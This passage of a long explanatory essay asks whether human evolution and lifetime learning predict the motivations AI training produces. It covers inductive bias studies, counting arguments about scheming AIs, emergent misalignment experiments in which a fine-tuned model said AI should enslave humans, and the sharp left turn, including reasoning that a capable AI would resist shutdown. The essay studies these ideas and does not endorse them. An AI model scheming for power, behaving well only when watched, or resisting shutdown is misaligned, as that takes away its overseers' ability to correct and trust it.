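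However, the billions of cases are less independent than they seem, because people have nearly the same genome and so nearly the same learning process. They can show how experience affects what a human brain comes to value, but not how much of this depends on the brain being human. The genome and its counterpart, the code that trains a network, also differ in content. A deer mouse's genome effectively contains instructions for digging a burrow, while the training code has none.

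*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, by Buckman, returns to evolution as the counterpart of training, but pairs lifetime learning with in-context learning instead. In in-context learning, a language model can pick up a new skill within a single session from instructions or a few examples, without any change to its weights. Buckman argues that this is quick and needs few examples, like human learning, while gradient descent is slow and needs an enormous amount of experience, like evolution. On this mapping, an ordinary language model is already the product of bi-level optimisation, because training shapes a learner that learns afresh in every session and usually loses what it learned when the session ends.

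Buckman acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because large language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters, and a model at the start of a session is far more capable than a newborn baby. Both differences suggest that weights contain much that people have to learn during life. Weights can also hold both concepts and the motivations that refer to them, so Turner's problem of access is less severe for a model than for a genome. Zador thinks training has to do the work of both evolution and lifetime learning, which would explain why training doesn't exactly match either one.

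Buckman doesn't discuss what AI systems will want, so the last row of the following table extends the idea to motivation.

| Mapping | What corresponds to the weights | What corresponds to deployment | Will the AI pursue its outer objective as such? | What will its goals and behaviour be like? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution as training (Yudkowsky, Soares) | Inherited human nature | Life in the modern world | No | Drives that once went with a high score, and may lead to very different behaviour in new conditions |
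| Lifetime learning as training (Byrnes, Pope, Turner) | An adult's brain connections | The same adult in new situations | Usually not | Goals recognisably related to what earned reward, and (for Pope) fairly stable as abilities grow |
| Evolution as training, in-context learning as lifetime learning (Buckman) | The genome | A lifetime of experience | Not unless something in the session leads it to | Inborn tendencies from training, and further goals that depend on the session |

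The mappings differ much less on whether an AI will pursue its training objective as such than on everything else. Someone who rejects the first mapping for the second still has reason to doubt that it will, but loses the main reason to expect its goals to look alien. Under the third mapping, long sessions are the greatest concern for developers. Two copies of the same model could come to want different things after weeks of separate work, as siblings raised in different homes do, and a short test before release would not reveal this.

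Davies and Russell's list of determination rules includes the rules that an animal's ancestry determines its gross physical structure and that "developmental environment determines fine structure of behavior". A baby from Korea adopted by a French family will grow up speaking French but will have the build of the birth parents. To predict the child's language, we should look at other children who grew up in France, whatever their ancestry. If goals are part of the fine structure of behaviour, the process that produced a learner is the wrong determinant for them, and we should compare systems that had similar experience.

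This rule has exceptions, as does the rule about nationality and language. Burrowing seems as detailed a behaviour as any, but in deer mice it depends on ancestry. Some human desires, such as a newborn's liking for sweetness, also come from ancestry, while others, such as an adult's loyalty to a football club, come from upbringing.

Pope expects language models to resemble people partly because they learn from human writing, which gives the two a similar developmental environment. The similarity is only partial, since reading about childhood is different from living through one. Even an identical environment would not be enough to determine the result. McCoy's 100 copies of BERT were trained on exactly the same examples, but they differed in whether they inferred from "the doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor.

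## Inductive bias as the determinant

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one solution rather than another that scores equally well in training. McCoy's copies of BERT all fitted the training data about equally well, so that data didn't determine how they would handle the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer. Several motivations can likewise earn the same reward, so inductive bias is another candidate for the shared feature that the argument from human evolution needs.

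### White dogs and three sources of bias

To illustrate the problem, Hanada describes a network that learns to tell cats from dogs. The training pictures include a few white dogs but no white cats. At least two rules fit every picture. One goes by the animal's shape, and the other calls every white animal a dog and classifies the rest by shape. The rules disagree only about white cats, which the network has never seen.

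Developers can influence the choice with weight decay, which adds a penalty of c × |θ|² to the loss, where |θ|² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and c is a small number the developer chooses. A large parameter then reduces the total loss only if it lowers the original loss by more than it adds to the penalty. Suppose that a weight of 1 on shape lowers the original loss by 0.6, while adding a weight of 1 on whiteness lowers it by only 0.002, because white dogs are rare. With c = 0.01, each weight adds 0.01 to the penalty, so the total loss is lower if the network uses shape alone. With c = 0.001, the total loss is lower if the network also uses whiteness, and it may then mistake a white cat for a dog.

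Ordinary training can have a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Hanada imagines that some of the dogs are huskies photographed in snow, and that no other animal in the data has a snowy background. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch of pictures, and a batch without huskies gives no support to the link between snow and dogs. If the steps are large enough, such batches can move the parameters away from that link.

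The bias in these examples can come from the architecture, the optimiser or earlier training. The architecture is how a network's parameters combine to produce its output. It makes some rules easier to express than others, and a network that received only the average colour of each picture could never learn about shape. The husky example shows that the optimiser also contributes. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) treats the optimiser separately from architecture and notes that a high learning rate can keep training away from solutions where the loss curves sharply. Earlier training leaves a network with features it can reuse. For example, a network that already recognises ears and muzzles needs only a small change to tell cats from dogs by shape.

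### Guessing networks at random

Researchers can separate the architecture's effect from the optimiser's by finding networks that fit the training data without using an optimiser. They draw all of a network's parameters at random, check whether the network fits the data, and repeat until one does. If this process finds some kinds of network more often than others, that bias must come from the architecture and the range from which the parameters were drawn.

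Such a preference is possible because many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains that if one region of good settings is twice as wide as another along each of N parameters, its volume is 2ᴺ times as large, a factor of about 10³⁰ for just 100 parameters. According to the volume hypothesis, the settings that do well on new data take up much more space than those that only fit the training data, so almost any search is likely to find them.

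In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared guessing with training on tasks that have two possible answers. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, typically stopping as soon as a network fitted every training example. They counted two networks as having learned the same function if they gave the same answers to a set of test examples. They then estimated how often random guessing would produce each function. These probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, yet gradient descent found the functions about as often as guessing would. They concluded that bias comes mainly from the architecture and less from the optimiser. Their estimates relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

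Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, guessed weights at random until a network fit the training data. With small training sets, the networks they found this way were about as accurate on new examples as those trained by gradient descent.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to a poor choice of starting parameters. They repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks that had to fit 16 pictures of handwritten zeros and sevens. With Chiang and colleagues' starting range, gradient descent classified 83.6% of new pictures correctly and guessing 82.8%. The large starting parameters made the loss tiny as soon as a network got every training picture right, so the slope almost vanished and training stopped improving the network. With standard starting parameters, gradient descent reached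 96.3%. Guessing was unaffected, because rescaling the parameters of these networks doesn't change their answers.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Making them wider improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected guessing, so they attributed the benefit to the optimiser. Making them deeper worsened the results of both methods in similar ways, which suggests that the architecture was the cause. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues proved that for a simpler type of model, guessing gets worse with width and better with depth. The effect of depth therefore seems to vary with the model and the task.

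Guessing quickly becomes impractical with more data. Someone who labels 16 pictures by tossing a coin will get them all right about once in 65,536 attempts, and with 32 pictures, about once in 4.3 billion. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, avoided this limit with a method from physics. It uses a random walk through the possible networks that is made less likely to return to levels of accuracy it has already visited often. This makes it possible to estimate how many networks there are at each level. Some runs took almost four weeks. The following results are for their basic network, which had to recognise ten handwritten digits and had parameters that could each take only two values.

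| Training pictures | Typical random network that fits them | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues found the same general trend with two other networks and a set of clothing pictures, though the gap didn't shrink at every step. The trend may explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples and the studies most favourable to the volume hypothesis used far more.

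Madhow and Wang (2026) proved in *Deep lifts* that guessing can also work for deep networks with ordinary continuous parameters. Their proof covers data that a small network could explain. A large network can imitate the small one in a vast number of slightly different ways, and these imitations take up far more of the parameter space than networks that fit the training data but fail elsewhere. Given enough examples, a random large network that fits the data will therefore usually do well on new data. The number of examples needed depends partly on the size of the smallest network that explains the data. The result still holds when some training labels are false.

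Architecture clearly accounts for much of the bias that makes networks accurate on new examples. But accuracy is an incomplete guide to motivation, because two AI systems with different motivations can be equally accurate. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, reports that the choice of optimiser can affect which function a network learns even when the errors on test data are statistically indistinguishable. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on three scrambled versions of the same digit pictures, one after another. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimiser forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with two more common optimisers, and stored what they had learned more compactly.

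The balance between these sources affects what humans and AI must have in common to develop similar motivations. If the bias came almost entirely from architecture, natural selection and gradient descent could search very differently and still arrive at similar motivations, provided they searched similar spaces. Evolution's lack of a gradient would then matter less, and the differences between a brain and a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, would matter more. Nobody can sample brains at random to see what motivations they produce, but biologists can do something similar with simpler products of evolution.

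### Simplicity in evolved forms

A genome affects an organism through development, much as parameters affect a network's behaviour through its architecture. If far more genomes lead to one form than to another, random mutations will produce the first form more often, even if both are equally fit.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, explain why the common forms should be simple ones. A monkey that types at random on a keyboard with M keys has a 1 in M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing a particular string of 1,000 digits. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, a string that repeats "01" 500 times becomes much more likely, because a program of 21 characters can print it. The chance of typing that program is 1 in M²¹. A form with repeated parts likewise needs fewer genetic instructions, so more genomes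 will produce it. In general, they expect that

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b)

where P(p) is the probability that a random genome produces form p, K(p) measures how long a description p needs, and a and b are constants for the system. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper limit on the probability.

Johnston and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which genomes specified square tiles and which of their edges would stick together. Every shape made of 16 tiles was equally fit, and there were 13,079,255 such shapes. The 17 most symmetric ones made up about 30% of the outcomes of evolution. If all the shapes had been equally likely, one of those 17 would have appeared about once in 770,000 runs. The frequencies also closely matched those from drawing genomes at random without selection. They compare this with the similar result that Mingard and colleagues had found for networks.

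Real molecules show a similar pattern. Protein complexes are much more symmetric than the full range of possible arrangements. RNA molecules 30 letters long could fold into about 3 million structures, but a database of natural ones contained only 17,603, and these were mostly simple. In a mathematical model of yeast cell division, the natural pattern of activity was the simplest Johnston and colleagues found and the most likely to arise from random parameters.

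Evidence beyond molecules is more limited. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds the same bias in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, computer-drawn figures that imitate development, but warns that it will be harder to demonstrate in real developing organisms. None of this work examined brains or motivations. Still, it is some of the best evidence that evolution and AI training share an inductive bias, and it suggests that the bias comes more from the space they search than from how they search it.

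### Can a preference for simplicity predict motivations?

Under a determination rule based on simplicity, learners with a strong preference for simple solutions would either all come to pursue their outer objective itself or all fail to. Humans and AI systems might well share this preference. The difficulty is that learners who share it may still differ in outcome, because what counts as simple depends on what the learner already has.

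Suppose that two motivations fit training equally well, and that each extra bit of description halves a motivation's probability. One is a set of five separate drives, which take 10 bits each. The other is the outer objective itself. A learner that has the concept of this objective needs only 10 bits to point to it, but a learner without the concept must first spend 500 bits on building it. (All of these figures are invented.)

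| Motivation | Learner without the concept | Learner with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate drives | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| The outer objective as such | 510 bits | 10 bits |

The first learner is almost certain to end up with the drives, as humans did. The second is about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as likely to end up with the outer objective. Both have the same preference for simplicity, so that preference doesn't determine whether a system pursues its outer objective. A language model is more like the second learner, but it also has concepts of what its developers intended, of paperclips and of much else. If each concept takes 10 bits to point to, and pursuing any of them would lead to a high score in training, a preference for simplicity doesn't favor one over another.

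A simple solution may also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that when a hard problem seems to have an easy solution, it probably relies on superficial features that happened to work in training. If every dog in the training pictures were white and every cat black, colour would be a much simpler way to tell them apart than shape. A preference for simple rules can therefore lead to the intended rule with one set of pictures and a shortcut with another.

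Networks also differ in how strongly they prefer simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by drawing a network's starting parameters from a wider range. Their networks learned rules that assign yes or no to each of 128 inputs. Each network trained on the answers for 64 inputs and had to predict the rest. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity made far fewer errors than those with a weak one when the rule was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

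A more detailed description of the bias would predict more. If it included the architecture, the optimiser, the starting parameters and the concepts already present, it might nearly determine the outcome for a given objective and dataset. But humans and AI systems differ in nearly all of these.

### Counting arguments

Some writers try to predict an AI's motivations without detailed knowledge of its inductive bias by considering how many of the possible motivations are bad. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines one such argument, which holds that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well in training so that it could gain power later, while few motivations consist of wanting to behave as the developers intend. Unless something favours those few, the argument concludes, training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls the argument "hazy" because it doesn't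 assume that every goal is equally likely.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't work. In Mingard's 2025 experiment, for example, the network could answer the 64 inputs it hasn't seen in 2⁶⁴ ways, all consistent with the training data. Only about one in 220 billion of these gets at least 90% of the answers right. Someone who just counted the possibilities would expect every network to fail, and a learner that picks evenly among them does no better than chance. Real networks often succeed because their bias is far from even. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting goals is equally uninformative. They also doubt that an AI has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill with one of many alternatives.

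Evan Hubinger, the lead author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings, or programs with more weight on the shorter ones, instead of functions. By that count, most of the possibilities do well on new data, so the method gives the right answer about ordinary networks. It might still suggest that schemers are likely, if more parameter settings produce them than produce an AI with the intended motivation.

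Hubinger's correction agrees with the studies of random guessing, but it means that a defender of the counting argument can no longer rely on the number of bad goals alone. In the earlier example of a thousand equally likely goals, the chance of a mismatch was 99.9%. But if the outer objective takes 10 bits to specify and each of the 999 alternatives takes 30, the outer objective is about a million times as likely as any one alternative, and the chance of a match is 99.9%. Which calculation applies depends on how easily a particular kind of network represents each goal, and nobody has measured this for the goals in dispute.

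Belrose and Pope are therefore right that merely counting possible goals is no evidence, but their reply doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. We can't infer how likely schemers are from the human case either. The motivations people ended up with, out of many possible ones, are some evidence of how easily genes could build those motivations in a brain, but little evidence of which motivations are easy for a language model to learn.

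### What earlier training puts in the network

Pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, also teaches it how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave. Later training can strengthen some of these patterns of behavior without building them from nothing.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved as a helpful assistant, on 6,000 programming tasks. Each answer in the training data contained an undisclosed security flaw, but the training had nothing to do with ethics or AI. When the researchers then asked the model a selected set of open questions on other subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

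The 6,000 tasks were consistent with both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (be an assistant that harms people), just as the cat and dog pictures were consistent with two rules about white animals. The model learned something close to the broad rule. In a control experiment, users in the training data said they wanted insecure code for a class on computer security. The training answers contained the same flaws, but the model didn't become broadly misaligned. The users' explanation removed the implication that the assistant was malicious, as the added instructions did in the experiments on inoculation prompting.

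OpenAI researchers looked for the cause inside the model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Miles Wang and colleagues, 2025). They found a pattern of activity that became stronger in the misaligned models. In pretraining text, this pattern was strongest on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good answers was also enough to restore normal behaviour.

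This explains how the broad rule was available to the model but not why training produced it instead of a narrow one. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice in one field only, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. The broad solution reached a lower loss than this narrow one, held up better when they disturbed the parameters, and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary pretraining text. The broad rule was therefore easier for a network with that history to learn, although a person might consider "give bad medical advice" the simpler instruction. The paper adds that a group of experts had failed to predict emergent misalignment when asked in advance, which suggests that general ideas about simplicity would have been little help in predicting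 it.

The content of pretraining text can also affect motivations directly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text with different amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training as an assistant weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards, and a choice in a test question is weaker evidence of a motivation than long-term behaviour. But the experiment deliberately varied the pretraining text, so it is good evidence that the text caused the difference.

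Earlier training makes some motivations much easier to reach than others, and the later reward may have played no part in creating them. But earlier training doesn't fully determine the result. McCoy's copies of BERT had identical pretraining and still generalized differently, and the models in Betley's main and control experiments behaved differently despite starting from the same parameters.

Evolution has no clear counterpart to pretraining. Early humans did inherit hunger, fear and parental care from older species, but selection for fitness had shaped those drives too. Pretraining has a different objective from the training that follows it, and it gives a model patterns of behaviour from people and characters who were pursuing their own aims. Human culture is a closer comparison, since children also absorb the motivations of the people and stories around them. But children already have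 inborn drives and reward circuitry when they do this, whereas a language model absorbs the culture first and developers then reward some of what it has learned.

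## The sharp left turn

An AI's motivations at the end of training may not show in its behaviour until its abilities have grown. Natural selection shaped human brains for foraging, but people used them to reach the Moon and to invent reliable contraception. Soares expects a similar transition in AI, which he calls the sharp left turn, where an AI's abilities extend to new domains but its alignment does not.

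The sharp left turn combines the prediction that AI will jump in ability with the prediction that alignment will fail to keep up. Neither implies the other. An AI could improve enormously in a month and still have the goals its developers intended, or it could improve gradually over twenty years while its alignment fell a little further behind each year.

Soares points to speed, altitude and carrying capacity as evidence for a jump. Natural selection improved all three in animals over a very long time, and then humans built machines that far exceeded any animal. He doesn't assume that an AI would have to redesign itself to make such a jump, since humans surpassed other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains.

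### Why ability might spread further than alignment

Soares and Yudkowsky give much the same argument for the prediction about alignment:

1. Ways of thinking that work in one domain mostly work in others, so many kinds of training teach an AI the same general skills.
2. The world corrects false beliefs and bad reasoning, because they lead to failed predictions and failed plans. It doesn't correct goals in this way.
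3. Training therefore pulls very different systems towards the same abilities, but nothing pulls them as strongly towards the goal their developers want.
4. A capable AI will find that some of the behaviour its developers trained into it, such as letting them switch it off, gets in the way of its goal.
5. So once its abilities extend far beyond its training, the alignment it showed earlier will probably fail.

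Yudkowsky illustrates the first step with cars. Any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones, so nobody can build a system that drives only red cars. Soares compares general ability to an "attractor well", a hollow that a ball rolls into from any side.

A standard model of choice makes the second step more exact. An agent picks the action a that gives the highest value of

Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

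where P(o | a) is the probability it assigns to outcome o if it takes action a, and U(o) is how much it wants that outcome. Suppose an AI thinks a new drug has a 90% chance of working, but the real chance is 20%. A series of failed trials will correct P. But if the AI wants high drug sales, no trial result will show it that it should have wanted healthy patients, so U stays the same. Soares calls the goal a free parameter, meaning a setting that good reasoning leaves open.

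For the fourth step, Yudkowsky imagines a system that has learned general arithmetic from many problems. Its trainers now want it to answer 555 when asked for 222 + 222, as an exception. They may succeed on the problems they train on, but the exception will probably fail on unfamiliar ones because it conflicts with the rest of the arithmetic the system has learned. He thinks accepting shutdown is a similar exception for a system that is good at achieving goals, since almost any goal is harder to achieve once the system is switched off.

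Soares describes how this might look to a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in many video games. The AI follows instructions in English, leaves a game when an operator tells it to, and answers moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes much more capable. Its training against wishful thinking carries over, because accurate beliefs help with any goal, but its willingness to be shut down does not.

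Yudkowsky expects such failures to come late. By his rough dates, humans took up farming after about 40,000 years of rapid advance, and their behaviour still served their genetic fitness fairly well. Contraception and much else arrived in a short burst near the end of the 10,000 years that followed. Developers also can't correct an AI by letting it do something lethal and then lowering its score, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on the training carrying over to dangerous ones.

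The second step is weaker than it looks, because a low score during training does correct a goal that leads to the wrong behaviour. Moving the coin in a small percentage of training levels largely stopped the CoinRun agents from running past it. The asymmetry between beliefs and goals therefore holds only for goals that score equally well in training, and for any period when an AI keeps learning about the world but nobody corrects its goals. Neither condition applies to an AI that developers keep testing and retraining, unless it has learned to behave well only when they are watching.

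A reader of Soares's post questions the fourth step. Accurate thinking and the relentless pursuit of goals may each have a general structure, the reader says, but an AI might become a superhuman scientist long before it learned to resist shutdown. The reader compares this to matter and energy, which are the same thing at a deep level. Someone who inferred from this before the industrial revolution that people would soon create huge amounts of matter would have been wrong, because the conversion takes far too much energy. Soares's argument depends on the two kinds of skill arriving at about the same time, and the human case can't show that they will in AI.

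### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that human capabilities jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. In most species, only genetic changes accumulate across generations, but human culture also passes on some of what each generation learns.

Pope estimates the effect from the figure of about 1.2 billion brain updates per generation. Natural selection takes one step in that time. If just one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the culture, then culture gains the equivalent of

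1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

updates per generation, so it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This assumes that an update to a brain is worth as much as a generation of selection, although Pope thinks it is probably worth more. The one ten-thousandth is a guess, and if the true share were a billionth, culture would be barely faster than genes. But people went from the first farms to space flight with almost the same genes, so the ratio must be large.

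On this account, nearly all of this learning went to waste until culture provided a way to keep some of it. Progress then accelerated sharply, although brains had been improving smoothly.

AI developers have no comparable reserve to release. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run and keep what it produces. Each new model starts from scratch but uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier runs together would amount to about 11% of the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on), so even perfect reuse of them would add little.

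Pope compares the argument from evolution to a warning about cars. Someone worries that a new car will explode because an earlier manufacturer's cars did, but that manufacturer was run by "insane space clowns" who used landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers' fuel tanks may still catch fire, but the earlier explosions provide no evidence about that risk.

Pope doesn't rule out rapid progress, since AI systems might speed up AI research or collect new data for their own training, for example by running biology experiments. Pope expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

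### The dispute over culture

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Pope is too confident about what happened to our ancestors. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Parents teach their young, beavers leave dams, and about a tenth of the neurons in some regions of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. If passing on what one has learned is so useful, and monkeys already had this machinery for imitation, it is strange that animals went so long without gaining much more from it.

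Kulveit suggests that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas rather than genes spread and competed. On this account, it gave rise to the use of fire, language and trade. People who could absorb more culture then had an advantage, so the human capacity to learn from others grew. Modern children learn far more from their elders than young chimpanzees do, but this may be a result of the jump in human abilities rather than its cause. Similarly, chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but this doesn't show that their ancestors were already disposed to be tame.

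To show how abrupt such a process could be, Kulveit imagines a world where repeating one string of 128 bits casts a spell that raises a person's fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could have had brains capable of passing on the string and still made no progress until somebody found it by chance. A commenter objects that without language, none of the other channels can carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit replies that this supports the point, because language is more like a piece of code than a quantity of data. A species can acquire the crucial part of a code suddenly, on this view.

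Mowshowitz accepts Pope's explanation but denies that AI is exempt. He compares AI systems that improve AI research to people who work out better ways to teach, and systems that collect training data to people who write books for their children. He also thinks that even if AI starts by helping with a few research tasks and only later helps with most of them, the whole change might take only a few years, whereas industrial civilisation took centuries.

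Pope replies that AI research by AI has little in common with human cultural growth, though collecting training data has somewhat more. But Pope mainly argues that a fast rise in ability isn't a sharp left turn unless alignment breaks at the same time. Pope had listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expected no advance to ruin any of the techniques. For example, a change of architecture might require engineers to adjust the settings for training on human feedback, but not to abandon the method. Mowshowitz thinks this doesn't address the worry that techniques will fail at levels of ability nobody has reached yet.

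Kulveit's objection does weaken Pope's conclusion, because Pope has to know why humans jumped in order to say that AI won't. There is also a problem if Pope is right about the cause. The human jump would then have come from a fast learner that had been losing its progress and began to keep it, and a language model, which usually loses what it learned when a session ends, is a learner of this kind. A reliable way to keep what models learn in millions of separate sessions would remove a bottleneck much like the one Pope describes. Whether this would cause a jump depends on how much they learn in those sessions compared with training, and the human figures can't tell us that. (A later section considers whether "no evidence" is too strong.)

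### Byrnes on generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks Pope has explained only part of human progress. Byrnes divides open-ended progress into three components: generating and sharing ideas, selecting the ones that work or make sense, and building new ideas on the ones kept. Pope's argument concerns how much information passes from one person to another, which belongs to the first component.

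A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without new data, but the rules of chess determined who had won each game. Mathematicians built most of their subject without an automatic checker, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. This sense improves with practice and also works in subjects such as law and military strategy, where no program can score the answers.

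Pope suggested that an AI would need new experiments to go far beyond human knowledge. Byrnes calls it "complete nonsense" to think that counting experiments could measure the AI's progress. He compares data to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because it takes discernment to decide which experiments are worth doing and what they mean. Some scientists have made far more progress per experiment than others, and papers that nobody has analysed properly probably contain many unnoticed results.

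The three components also explain why alignment might not keep up with ability. Each cycle gives people new knowledge and new options, so their own activity causes the distribution shift. The experiments and logic that produced the knowledge work in any situation, but drives that suited the old situations may not suit the new ones.

In Byrnes's story, a designer named Ev leaves her humans alone for 100,000 years and is surprised by what they have become. Ev represents future programmers, and her absence represents a period in which AI systems work things out without close supervision. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years. Her surprise therefore comes from a continuing process, unlike the single release of stored-up learning that Pope describes.

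Byrnes also thinks the surprises tend in one direction. Ice cream, television and fentanyl all act on inborn drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did. A given person may not want to take fentanyl, but a technological society seems to drift towards such things over time. People's strongest values come from social drives, which have so far been harder to satisfy artificially, though Byrnes worries that virtual friends will change this. An AI with human-like social drives could drift in the same way.

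### Do AI systems now have all three?

In his 2025 review, Byrnes judged that publicly available models did not have the full set to any significant degree. They could often tell whether an idea made sense, but the judgement didn't last. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and textbooks leave out theories that have failed. A model could build on its corrections only within one session or when developers trained it again. Byrnes was cautious about how long this would remain true.

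Research in 2026 has made part of that judgement out of date. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each one worked on a single fault in another model, such as deception or a tendency to flatter users. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the faulty model for about half an hour, checked the model's scores on safety benchmarks and tried to improve on them.

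The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied. These methods also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, but their methods did less well. Starting the automated researchers off with human ideas didn't help.

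These systems completed the whole cycle, at least within one project, of generating ideas, selecting among them and building on the results, without a person involved in each step. However, they selected ideas using public benchmarks, which are more like the rules of chess than a mathematician's discernment. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they could measure success, and they contrast them with tasks where human judges could miss an AI's mistakes. The changes also went into the faulty model's weights, not those of the AI systems doing the research. So the experiment shows that AI can run the cycle when something outside it supplies the score, but it doesn't show how far AI can go without an external score.

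The result also bears on a disagreement about using AI to solve alignment. *Alignment is not solved* reports that over 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code and began to audit models for misalignment. It argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher of human ability could too. Byrnes had called such hopes a "chicken-and-egg error" because he expected that AI could replace human researchers only after it had become dangerous. AI has outperformed experienced researchers on measurable faults sooner than his argument would suggest. Byrnes may still be right about research whose results are hard to check, which includes much of the work on systems more capable than people.

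### Millidge's opposite thesis

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) disputes the prediction that alignment will fall behind capabilities. Millidge argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, so an AI's sense of what people want should generalize further than its ability to act. Most people, for instance, oppose creating a super-plague but have no idea how to make one.

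Part of the evidence comes from AI training, where developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores a language model's answers. The reward model can be a small addition to the main model and works well without much effort, which suggests that human preferences are simple to represent once a network understands the world. Language models also learn these preferences from ordinary text, because people write about them constantly. Similarly, children know very well what they want, even in unfamiliar situations, long before they are good at getting it.

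Millidge adds that mistakes about values are easier to guard against than mistakes about how the world works. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and will usually do fine, but caution alone can't make a plan succeed if the AI is unsure how the world works. Checking a mathematical proof is also generally easier than finding one. Checking isn't always the easier task, though. Anyone can say that a program has no security flaws, but confirming it may be extremely hard, and so may checking whether a complicated plan will do more good than harm.

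An accurate reward model can also fail when an AI searches for its mistakes. Suppose a reward model wrongly approves one in every thousand bad plans. It will probably reject any single bad plan, but an AI that searches through 10,000 of them should find about ten that pass. Millidge acknowledges this danger, particularly where the AI is much more powerful than the reward model, and says he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in some kinds of agent.

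Soares could accept most of Millidge's evidence. He expects AI to understand human values, and said in 2022 that good answers from an AI to moral questions would not reassure him. Chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but this doesn't mean that chimpanzees with enhanced intelligence would be more likely to give up their hunger drive and eat purely for the sake of fitness. Millidge has shown that knowledge of values can generalize widely, but Soares's prediction is about whether that knowledge will guide what the AI does.

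Byrnes traces much of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If an AI is robustly motivated to be helpful, that motivation can guide it in situations well beyond its abilities, and it can ask people when it is unsure. Most people have used language models this way so far. But if the AI repeatedly changes its own ideas and options without anyone checking, its motivation has to survive changes that nobody tested. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about that case, which he considers neither safe by default nor hopeless. He also mentions that we could avoid the problem by giving AI social and moral drives we approve of and accepting whatever it comes to want, as people already do with their grandchildren.

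### How far alignment training carries over today

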